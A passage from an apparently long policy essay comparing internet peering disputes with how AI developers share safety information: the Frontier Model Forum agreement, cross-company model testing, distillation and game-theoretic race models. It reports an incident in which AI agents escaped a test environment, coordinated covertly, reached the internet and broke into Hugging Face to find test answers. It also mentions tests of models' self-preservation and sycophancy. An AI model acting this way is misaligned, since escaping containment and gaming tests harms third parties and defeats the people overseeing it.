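*Commercial hostility* is the hardest explanation to test. One contributor to NANOG thought that Level 3 had "declared war" on Cogent because Cogent's low prices were dragging down everyone else's. Nobody outside Level 3 could have known whether that was its motive, and a network that wanted to punish a low-priced rival would complain about traffic ratios just as one with a real grievance would. Hostility seems most plausible in the Hurricane Electric case, where connecting would cost very little. Even there, Cogent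 could simply be calculating that it benefits when a strong competitor's IPv6 service is incomplete.

Cogent took part in all three major splits that Renesys measured and in the IPv6 dispute. These disputes may therefore partly reflect Cogent's habit of refusing to pay and waiting for the other side to reconnect, rather than a general weakness of peering.

### When courts and regulators stepped in

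American officials have mostly just threatened to intervene in peering disputes. Congress did this in 2005, and the Level 3 dispute ended that month, though customers' anger had probably already decided the outcome. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, gave itself the power to hear complaints about interconnection case by case. It gave up that power in 2017 and tried to take it back in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the new rules in January 2025.

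The European Commission has been reluctant to make content companies pay. *What is a fair share of cost between network operators and peering*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says that the Commission's proposed Digital Networks Act of January 2026 contains no such duty but would create a voluntary conciliation service. Steptoe also describes a dispute-resolution mechanism that could eventually let national regulators set fees, which is close to what Deutsche Telekom has asked for. The German rulings may matter more in the meantime, because they made a company pay without any new law.

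South Korea went furthest by requiring its large internet providers, from 2016, to pay one another for the traffic they sent, which they had previously exchanged for free. A provider that hosted popular content now owed money to its rivals, so it had a reason to charge content companies more.

Facebook had been serving other providers' customers from equipment inside KT, one of the three big Korean networks. After the payment rule took effect, it sent some of that traffic abroad, and those customers' connections slowed. The regulator fined Facebook in 2018, but the courts cancelled the fine. The government softened the rule in 2020 by exempting traffic that was roughly in balance.

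Netflix asked a Seoul court to declare that it owed the provider SK Broadband nothing, and lost in 2021. The two companies ended their lawsuits in 2023 with a commercial partnership, much as Deutsche Telekom and Cloudflare did three years later. Twitch, a video-streaming site, left South Korea in February 2024, saying that network fees there were ten times higher than in most other countries. The Korean rules, which were supposed to settle who pays, instead moved the dispute from the networks to the content companies.

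### How much a few disputes matter

A defender of informal peering could reply that the same few disputes come up every time. The 2016 survey counted 1.9 million peering agreements, and only a handful have ever made the news. On this view, the famous breakdowns are too rare to be strong evidence against peering.

The comparison undercounts failures, because the public hears about a disconnection only when customers are cut off, which transit usually prevents. Level 3 said in 2005 that it had reviewed many other peering relationships in the same way "with little or no disruption". The comparison also overcounts successes, because many of the surveyed agreements carried almost no traffic, and a dispute between Comcast and Netflix affects more people than thousands of those agreements combined.

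A better test is to multiply each split's percentage share of the world's address blocks, as measured by Renesys, by its length in days. This gives about 9 for Level 3, 24 for Telia and 10 for Sprint. By this measure, the Telia split did the most damage, though it is the least famous of the three. The total is about 43, which means that on an average day from 2005 to 2008 these splits affected 0.03% of address blocks.

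Even the affected blocks lost only part of the internet. The Renesys percentages imply that the routing table had roughly 271,000 blocks in late 2008. A customer captive to Sprint lost contact with 2,349 of them, or 0.9%, and a customer captive to Cogent lost 2.4%. About one in 2,400 of all possible pairs of blocks could not communicate. Address blocks differ greatly in size and importance, and being unable to reach a court or an employer is serious even if the rest of the web works. But complete splits between large carriers have been rare, short and limited.

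The defence is weakest on congestion, which a count of depeerings would miss because the networks stay connected. Comcast had about 20 million broadband customers at the start of 2014, and Netflix accounted for roughly a third of the data that North American households downloaded in the evening. Netflix's slowdown on Comcast lasted for months, and other large broadband companies had similar problems. Deutsche Telekom's customers had poor connections to Cloudflare for years.

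The disputes also mostly involved companies with written contracts. Level 3 and Cogent had one, Sprint and Cogent had a trial agreement, and Meta had been paying under a contract for a decade. These cases are therefore weak evidence that handshake agreements are fragile. They more strongly suggest that peering is least reliable between large companies with a lot of traffic at stake, with or without a contract.

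## What AI developers share with one another now

Six of the largest AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed an agreement on sharing safety information. Most networks that peer have no written agreement. The developers' voluntary agreement defines what they may share and gives them some legal protection when they do, but each company still decides whether to tell its rivals anything. The developers therefore depend on informal norms too, and outsiders can see very little of how well those norms work.

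### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had signed by 28 March 2025, the date of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities*, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to get into a model without authorisation or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attempt and the technical signs that identify it.
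- *Capabilities of concern*, the FMF's term for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

The list has no category for incidents. A company could share part of what it learned from an incident, such as the flaw an AI agent exploited, but an account of what went wrong and who missed it does not clearly fit any category. The gap is odd because the FMF wants near misses left mainly to voluntary channels, and this is its members' main one.

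The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) worked with its members' lawyers and technical experts for about a year to settle the scope of information sharing and its legal protections. They limited sharing to serious risks to national security and public safety, and only members receive the information. The FMF's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says the system keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, but does not explain how. By contrast, the network engineers' group NSP-SEC published its rules on forwarding messages and on commercial use, so outsiders could at least judge whether the rules made sense.

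Before the agreement, the FMF tried the idea on material its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies.

According to the February update, members have since shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A developer that receives a repository can run the jailbreaks against its own models to see which ones work. Members have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker.

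A collection of jailbreaks is probably one of the easier things for AI developers to share. Like the know-how that the steel engineers von Hippel studied traded with one another, it is useful to everybody, and a company gains little from being the only one to have it.

The FMF has not published how many items its members shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, or which companies contributed. It also has not said whether any member refused a request, or whether a warning ever led a company to fix something. It says only that the information has supported members' efforts to make their models safer and more secure. From what it has published, all six companies could be sharing every serious finding within hours, or two of them could be contributing nearly all the information.

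In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the FMF's executive director told a US House subcommittee in June that channels like this should favour useful signals over volume. That is a fair objection to counting messages, but the FMF could publish how many vulnerabilities its members repaired after a warning, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from that number.

Some developers are also outside the agreement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the members do not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any startups or smaller companies. In February the FMF said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI developers.

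### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each gave the other access through its programming interface, which lets outside software query a model, and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with misuse, try to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, had some tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

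OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They did well at prioritizing their developer's instructions over conflicting ones from users, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to elicit made-up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these questions and got more wrong.

The companies warned that the comparison was not exact, partly because each knew its own models much better than its rival's. The stakes were also fairly low, because all the models were already on the market, and by the time the results appeared OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

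This exchange was more like peering than a jailbreak warning is, because both companies benefited at the same time. It also survived a dispute in early August, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

People at both companies said they would like to do more of this testing. It is unclear whether they have, and one round between two companies is not enough to establish a norm.

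### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers object when foreign companies do it without permission, using deception to get access to a leading model and then asking it enormous numbers of questions.

Developers lose business when another company distills their models, but distillation also matters for safety because, as Meserole explained to the subcommittee, it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If that company then releases its copy for anyone to download, people can use it with no developer watching for misuse.

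Google and OpenAI each published evidence of distillation attempts on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did so on 23 February. According to Just Security, the three disclosures reveal a pattern of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese labs. Meserole has testified that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber abilities in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. Neither estimate isolates the effect of distillation, since the labs that are catching up also do their own research.

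A single developer can see only part of a distillation campaign. If a lab spreads a million questions evenly over accounts at four companies, each company sees 250,000, which may not stand out from a large customer's activity. If one company notices and closes the accounts, the lab can send that company's share of the questions to the other three.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed information the companies could usefully exchange, including details that identify suspicious accounts, where on the internet those accounts connect from, how they behave, and "hashed" prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

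In April 2026, press reports said FMF members were working together to detect distillation. But in testimony that Just Security quotes, Meserole said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed antitrust concerns for both.

The two versions are compatible if the members had discussed detection but not countermeasures. One developer can tell another what a suspicious account looks like without either promising to act. But agreeing to close the same accounts, or to restrict who can buy access to a new model, would be a joint decision by competitors about whom to serve.

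The April reports may still have made the cooperation sound more advanced than it was. "Joint detection" suggests that companies were passing each other live data about suspicious accounts, whereas Meserole described cautious conversations about how to recognise distillation. Meserole had some reason to emphasise the obstacles, having asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share. Just Security goes further, stating that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation at all. The quotations support this for countermeasures but not for detection. The article's writers had also helped with a bill that would loosen the legal limits on sharing.

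Distillation ought to be one of the easiest problems for these companies to cooperate on. The culprits are outsiders, every member loses money to them, and a list of suspicious accounts reveals little about how anyone's model works. But by the time Meserole testified, members had only discussed detection. Each company's precautions are only as good as its rivals', because a foreign lab needs access to just one of several comparable models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3, even though Anthropic had taken precautions.

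### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they expected to find answers to the test. The sequence of events below comes from three OpenAI accounts: the public notice of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), with its later updates; *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026); and the technical report released alongside it in August.

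| Date (2026) | Who knew or told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the people leading the response do not know about the message board or why it matters |
| By 8 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, a software supplier, about a flaw the agents had used |
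| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved and contacts the company, and the two find that their evidence matches |
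| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection the day OpenAI found it, and told the public a day later. This was fast, partly because Hugging Face, in its own investigation, had already recorded one of OpenAI's server names and an outside account that the agents used.

OpenAI was much slower to notice anything wrong. The July notice stated that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, which could suggest that OpenAI caught the break-in itself. According to the technical report, the alert on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion, concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own network. When OpenAI first called Hugging Face on 17 July, it thought it might be one of the victims.

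Warning signs in late May showed that agents meant to work alone had found a way to communicate and get online, about six weeks before they attacked another company. Other developers would most want to hear about this kind of near miss. But the information did not even reach the right people inside OpenAI, and an agreement between companies cannot help with a warning that no one has recognised as important.

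OpenAI informed the companies directly affected by the incident. It reported software flaws to JFrog and said it would notify the owners of other services where agents had used exposed login details. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own findings on the models' behaviour. OpenAI's July notice and updates do not mention any separate warning to rival developers, who may have learned about it from the news.

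Other people in the field wanted more information than OpenAI first gave. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asking for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Within four days Hugging Face had published a report, 23 pages long according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI contributed to that report and released a short update of its own, but did not publish its full account for another month.

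Unlike a private channel, publication also reaches developers outside the FMF. This matters because OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. But publication is slower. Rivals running similar tests in late July had to rely on a preliminary account, and the full explanation of how the agents came to cooperate appeared five weeks after OpenAI first admitted responsibility.

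### The weaknesses in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic handled their cryptographic findings much more secretively. They told the government months before they told the public, and it is not clear when they told each other.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei names no sources for this and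 could not establish whether all the companies agreed.

The public first heard from the government that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US agencies announced this on 2 December. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement three days after the announcement.

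In that statement, the companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. But they have chosen not to publish exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how prompt they were. They do not say whether either warned the other. They must have been in contact by 5 December to write a joint statement, but officials who had heard from both could have put them in touch. Google did not sign the statement, and it does not mention the FMF, although such a finding seems to fall clearly within the FMF's third category.

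In this case, each company reported to the government, which could then compare the findings and decide who else should know. Network engineers did nearly the opposite with the Conficker worm, sharing information with one another first and sometimes keeping sensitive details from the police. Reporting to the government may be sensible when a leak could help a foreign intelligence service read other people's messages. But a developer outside these talks could rediscover the same weaknesses without knowing how dangerous they were.

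The secrecy left everybody else poorly informed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the discoveries break them or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. Without these details, people online spread rumours that common forms of encryption had collapsed and that banks were days or weeks from disaster. The joint statement also had to explain that the discoveries were unrelated to research Anthropic had recently published on possible weaknesses in some newer encryption methods.

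The companies did tell the public one practical thing, that they are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Other organisations can judge from this how seriously the companies take the problem.

### Have companies kept their promises to share?

Two groups of researchers have used public documents to score developers' promises to share information. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to share information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole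 team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The FMF's six members took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten. Four of the indicators concern sharing information:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 |
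| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 |
| That forum or mechanism shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |

Every company met the third indicator because all of them belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. The researchers could not tell whether the consortium's members exchanged information about risks, so they did not count membership towards the fourth indicator. Most of the seven companies that met the fourth indicator did so because they belonged to the FMF. The scores therefore partly measure whether companies joined a group, regardless of what they told its other members.

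Wang and colleagues also counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, three months before the FMF's members announced their agreement. A company that shared a great deal in private without disclosing it would have scored zero.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

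One criterion covered sharing information with other companies and governments. Anthropic and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, each scored 90% because they specified what they would share and with whom. Anthropic, for example, promised to tell the FMF and government AI institutes about AI abilities that could help with biological or chemical weapons. Amazon scored 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less, typically because they wrote that they "may" share information or because they did not name a recipient.

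OpenAI's results show that these two measures can differ widely. It met all four sharing indicators in the White House study but scored 10% on the sharing criterion for frameworks. It had also signed the FMF agreement and let Anthropic test its models. A company can evidently share information without promising to, and G42's 90% score on the framework criterion does not prove that it has shared anything.

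Written promises can also change quickly. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August its framework said only that the company "may" do so. Anthropic replaced its own framework while Stelling and colleagues were still writing, so their 90% figure for Anthropic probably describes the older version.

Neither study could measure whether a developer that found something dangerous told the others in time for them to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done to meet it. The FMF's progress update came almost eleven months after its members announced their agreement and contains no figures on what they shared.

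## Whether AI developers meet the conditions that sustain peering

The Frontier Model Forum's members publish no count of what they share, so outsiders can only judge whether an informal norm of sharing could last by looking at the companies' incentives. Those incentives differ a lot between vulnerabilities, incidents and dangerous-capability findings. A developer gives up little by sharing a jailbreak and much more by admitting to an accident. Developers can also hide that they are withholding some kinds of information far more easily than others.

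### Mutual gain

Suppose developer A finds a jailbreak that also works on developer B's model. If A shares the prompt, B can test it the same day and start on a fix. Sharing it reveals that A's model had the weakness, but this puts A at almost no disadvantage because B's model has it too. A would also gain no research lead by keeping quiet. If the prompt leaked before B fixed its model, it would help attackers, though people who spend their time looking for jailbreaks may well have found it already.

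Incident reports are riskier for the sender. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes what developers can learn from one another's accidents: how safeguards fail in practice, when to revise their own safety policies, and what to plan for in an emergency. If OpenAI had told its rivals in June 2026 about the warning signs that came before the Hugging Face break-in, those companies could have checked their own test environments within days. But OpenAI would have received nothing in return at that point, and it would have admitted to competitors, and perhaps eventually to courts and investors, that its agents had got around its controls.

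A dangerous-capability finding may be worth even more to the receiver. If A tells B that its unreleased model gives real help with a biological weapon, B knows to test for the same ability before releasing its own. But A has also revealed what its next model can do, and perhaps which change in training produced the ability. If the news leaks, attackers learn which model is worth stealing. Developers also tend to make these findings at a bad time for sharing, while testing a model they are about to sell. The aerospace engineers von Hippel studied stopped trading know-how shortly before a big contract award.

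The FMF agreement tries to reduce these drawbacks by restricting how recipients may use shared information. According to the Frontier Model Forum, members may use it for nine listed purposes, all connected with safety or security, such as fixing their own weaknesses and designing tests. This should work well for a file of jailbreaks, but it works less well for news that a model became good at something after longer training, because an engineer who has read that cannot forget it, and nobody could prove that it influenced a later product.

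Delay also reduces what a developer gives up by sharing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vulnerability may become irrelevant within months as models change, and treats this as a reason to share faster. But a research lead also loses value over time. If A describes a dangerous ability on the day it releases the model, it gives away little that rivals could not soon discover by using the model. Foreign developers, which are some months behind, would still hear in time to prepare, but rivals level with A might not.

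There is demand for sharing. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank priorities for AI security, and information and incident sharing came second in importance. Several of the paper's writers work for companies that sell AI security services, but they don't list sharing among the recommendations that could bring those companies business. The ranking doesn't show that any particular company would contribute its share, since a company may want to receive warnings without wanting to send them.

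### Detection of breaches

A withheld finding is much harder to notice than a dropped route, and the earlier formula for imperfect detection shows how much this matters. Suppose two developers each learn one thing per round. Sharing it gives the receiver a benefit *b* and costs the sender *c*. If both share, each gets *b* − *c*. If neither shares, each gets nothing, and a developer that listens without sharing gets *b*. If the other side notices the silence with probability *q* and then stops sharing for good, keeping quiet does not pay as long as

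*d* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *q*(*b* − *c*)),

where *d* is again the weight a developer puts on the next round. The values below are illustrations and not measurements.

| Kind of information | Benefit to receiver (*b*) | Cost to sender (*c*) | Chance of noticing silence (*q*) | Lowest *d* that sustains sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Incident | 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
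| Dangerous-capability finding | 10 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Other values would change the thresholds, but the order is fairly robust because senders lose the least by sharing vulnerabilities and vulnerabilities are the hardest to hide. For incidents, reducing what the sender loses by sharing helps about as much as improving detection. Cutting *c* from 3 to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.50, and raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers it to 0.56. For capability findings, cutting *c* from 6 to 2 still leaves a threshold of 0.83.

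The values of *q* are above zero because secrets sometimes come out. When a jailbreak becomes public and one company's model already resists it, the others may suspect that the company knew. An accident that harms another business gives that business a reason to investigate, as Hugging Face did. Outsiders may discover a dangerous ability once the model is on sale and they can test it. But near misses, which harm nobody outside the company, can stay hidden for good, even though rivals could learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

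Discovering cheating late can still deter it, if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed pace. Whenever the leading AI system is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one version of the model, rivals see a firm's newest work only after a fixed lag. If the danger is moderate, the firms keep holding back only if the lag is below a maximum, because a longer lag lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

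The maximum tolerable lag depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. With values from one of the paper's examples and a constant risk, it is 0.61 units of the model's time when the risk is 0.9. When the risk is a third lower, at 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09 units, about a seventh as long. The model is about slowing down rather than sharing information, but the temptation to cheat is similar because in both cases a firm profits until its rivals find out.

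Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing but cannot start again. If news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, but if it travels quickly, each is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Developers with findings to share could likewise each wait for the other to go first. They can avoid this by sharing at the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models and published the results on the same day.

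### A continuing relationship

Networks expect to exchange traffic for as long as the internet exists, but some people expect the AI race to end with one developer so far ahead that it no longer needs the others. If every developer knew when that would happen, none would have a reason to cooperate just before it and, expecting this, none would cooperate earlier either.

Nobody knows when the exchange will end, so the chance of an ending only lowers *d*. Suppose an item of each kind comes up once a quarter, and there is a 20% chance each year that the exchange ends. Leaving out ordinary impatience, *d* is about 0.95. In the illustration, that is high enough for vulnerabilities and incidents but slightly too low for capability findings. Even with a 50% chance each year, *d* would be 0.84, which is barely enough for incidents.

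The harder problem is that the chance of an ending differs between developers. A developer that believes it is about to pull decisively ahead expects to need its rivals less, so its own *d* falls, and its rivals may not know. That developer is also the most likely to have alarming findings, so the norm would be weakest at the company whose warnings matter most.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building human-level AI first. If the companies believed this promise, they could expect to work together after the race. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualify, and the charter binds only the company that falls behind.

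#### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Sharing could also make a decisive race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 and subtracts it from its capability, and the team with the highest result wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, so when *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

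The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, disaster is most likely between two bitter rivals when both teams' capabilities are known to both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When teams are less hostile and skill matters less, the danger is greatest if each team knows only its own capability. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but no real developer can be that ignorant.

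The result is a reason not to share capability findings, which reveal how strong a rival's unreleased model is. It hardly applies to jailbreaks, because a prompt that defeats a safeguard reveals little about which developer is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could reduce their enmity by sharing discoveries, and that secrecy can hinder trust. Disclosure might therefore reduce the risk from enmity but increase the risk from teams knowing each other's capabilities.

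Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax the assumption that the team with the highest result always wins. In their model, two states compete, and the chance of winning depends on the lead and on a number *m* that measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99% chance if *m* is 10. Learning about a rival can then make a race less intense, because a state may discover that the gap between them is too large for racing to be worthwhile. To illustrate the danger of not knowing, the paper quotes Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

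They conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when small leads are highly decisive. They expect this exception to be more common for a technology that improves on an existing one, where people know how research effort turns into results. AI developers mostly extend a known kind of model, which suggests that public knowledge could be the more dangerous option. But their models' abilities also often surprise them, as reportedly happened in cryptography, and this unpredictability makes small leads less decisive.

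These models also treat the race as a single contest, so there are no later rounds in which to reward or punish anyone. In some models, the loser keeps something. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a player that loses safely a payoff of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, the loser still has a business and a reason to stay on good terms.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models an endless race between two firms. Fudenberg and Koh find that permanent restraint cannot last when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, restraint is stable but constant racing is not. At risks in between, either can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, although both would be better off with restraint.

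The companies' statements fit the middle case. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who soon supported the idea. The speakers risked little by saying this, but their remarks suggest that the heads of the leading companies would rather avoid a race to a decisive lead, which makes a shared future more plausible.

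### A usable sanction

A network can depeer a partner that abuses the connection. Developers could similarly stop sending warnings to a company that never sends any, but this could harm bystanders more seriously. If one developer withholds a jailbreak that helps people carry out cyberattacks, the other's model stays open to abuse, and most of the victims will have no part in the dispute. Depeering also harmed bystanders, but Sprint's customers only lost access to part of the internet for three days.

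The threat is stronger if a company caught hiding one kind of information loses access to every kind. In the illustration, a developer gains 9 points per round from exchanging information about vulnerabilities, 3 from incidents and 4 from capability findings. If it stood to lose all 16 when caught hiding any of these, the threshold would fall from 0.83 to 0.48 for incidents and from 0.97 to 0.88 for capability findings.

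However, most of those 16 points could come from warnings that protect the public. If members agreed never to withhold urgent warnings, and these were worth 12 of the 16 points, the thresholds would go back up to 0.79 and 0.97. A sanction that responsibly exempts urgent warnings is therefore fairly weak.

A developer can still withhold some things without endangering anyone. It can stop helping a rival's engineers with non-urgent problems, decline to test the rival's models, or keep back test data that saves money but fixes no known flaw. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but not its access for safety testing. The FMF could do the same by sending urgent warnings to everyone and its other material only to members that contribute. Gekker and colleagues recommend tying the benefits of membership to contributions, to prevent companies from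 taking without giving.

*The IAEA Solution*, a study of rivalry between great powers, describes an arrangement in which the leader in a technology shares some discoveries with a competitor that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. If the competitor breaks the agreement, the leader can sanction it by ending the sharing. This arrangement suits a leader and a developer some way behind better than two developers at the same level, which have less to teach each other.

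Customers could impose a stronger sanction than rivals can. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer that ignores safety precautions may be found out in any round. If it is, it earns nothing that round because nobody adopts its product. Real customers are unlikely to be this strict, and they can't punish an accident they never hear about. A company that reports its own near misses may even lose more customers than one that hides them.

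In Fudenberg and Koh's model of restraint, the punishment for speeding up is that both firms then race for ever. The threat is credible as long as the risk is not too high, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. But the model includes only the firms' profits. A race would also endanger everyone else, so a government would have good reason not to want companies to rely on this threat.

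### Trusted membership

The six FMF members meet this condition reasonably well among themselves, but it is harder to meet with developers outside the FMF. The members know who the other members are, have signed the same agreement, and all have models that the information could protect.

No current group includes all the important American companies. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that six companies signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. They included xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, which is not an FMF member. Amazon and Microsoft, which are members, did not sign. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a sharing centre that would include xAI, the FMF's leading developers, companies that run data centres, and security agencies such as the NSA and FBI. Including xAI would close the most obvious gap, but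 the centre would also bring in security agencies, with which Conficker researchers were sometimes reluctant to share information.

Adding members has drawbacks even if all of them are honest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. With more members, a leak could also start in more places, and a member could more easily contribute nothing without anybody noticing.

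Chinese laboratories are the hardest case. Several release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Just Security notes that users can cheaply train away such a model's refusals. A jailbreak warning is therefore less useful to an open-weight developer, who cannot fix the copies people already have. A warning about a dangerous capability is more useful, because the developer can withhold the model only before releasing it.

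Some of the developers that most need to hear about dangerous capabilities are among those the Frontier Model Forum's members trust least. A detailed finding might also help them copy an American model. A short warning could reduce that risk. A developer could tell all the others which test to run before release without saying how its own model scored or was trained. The choice of test would still reveal something, but much less than a full report would.

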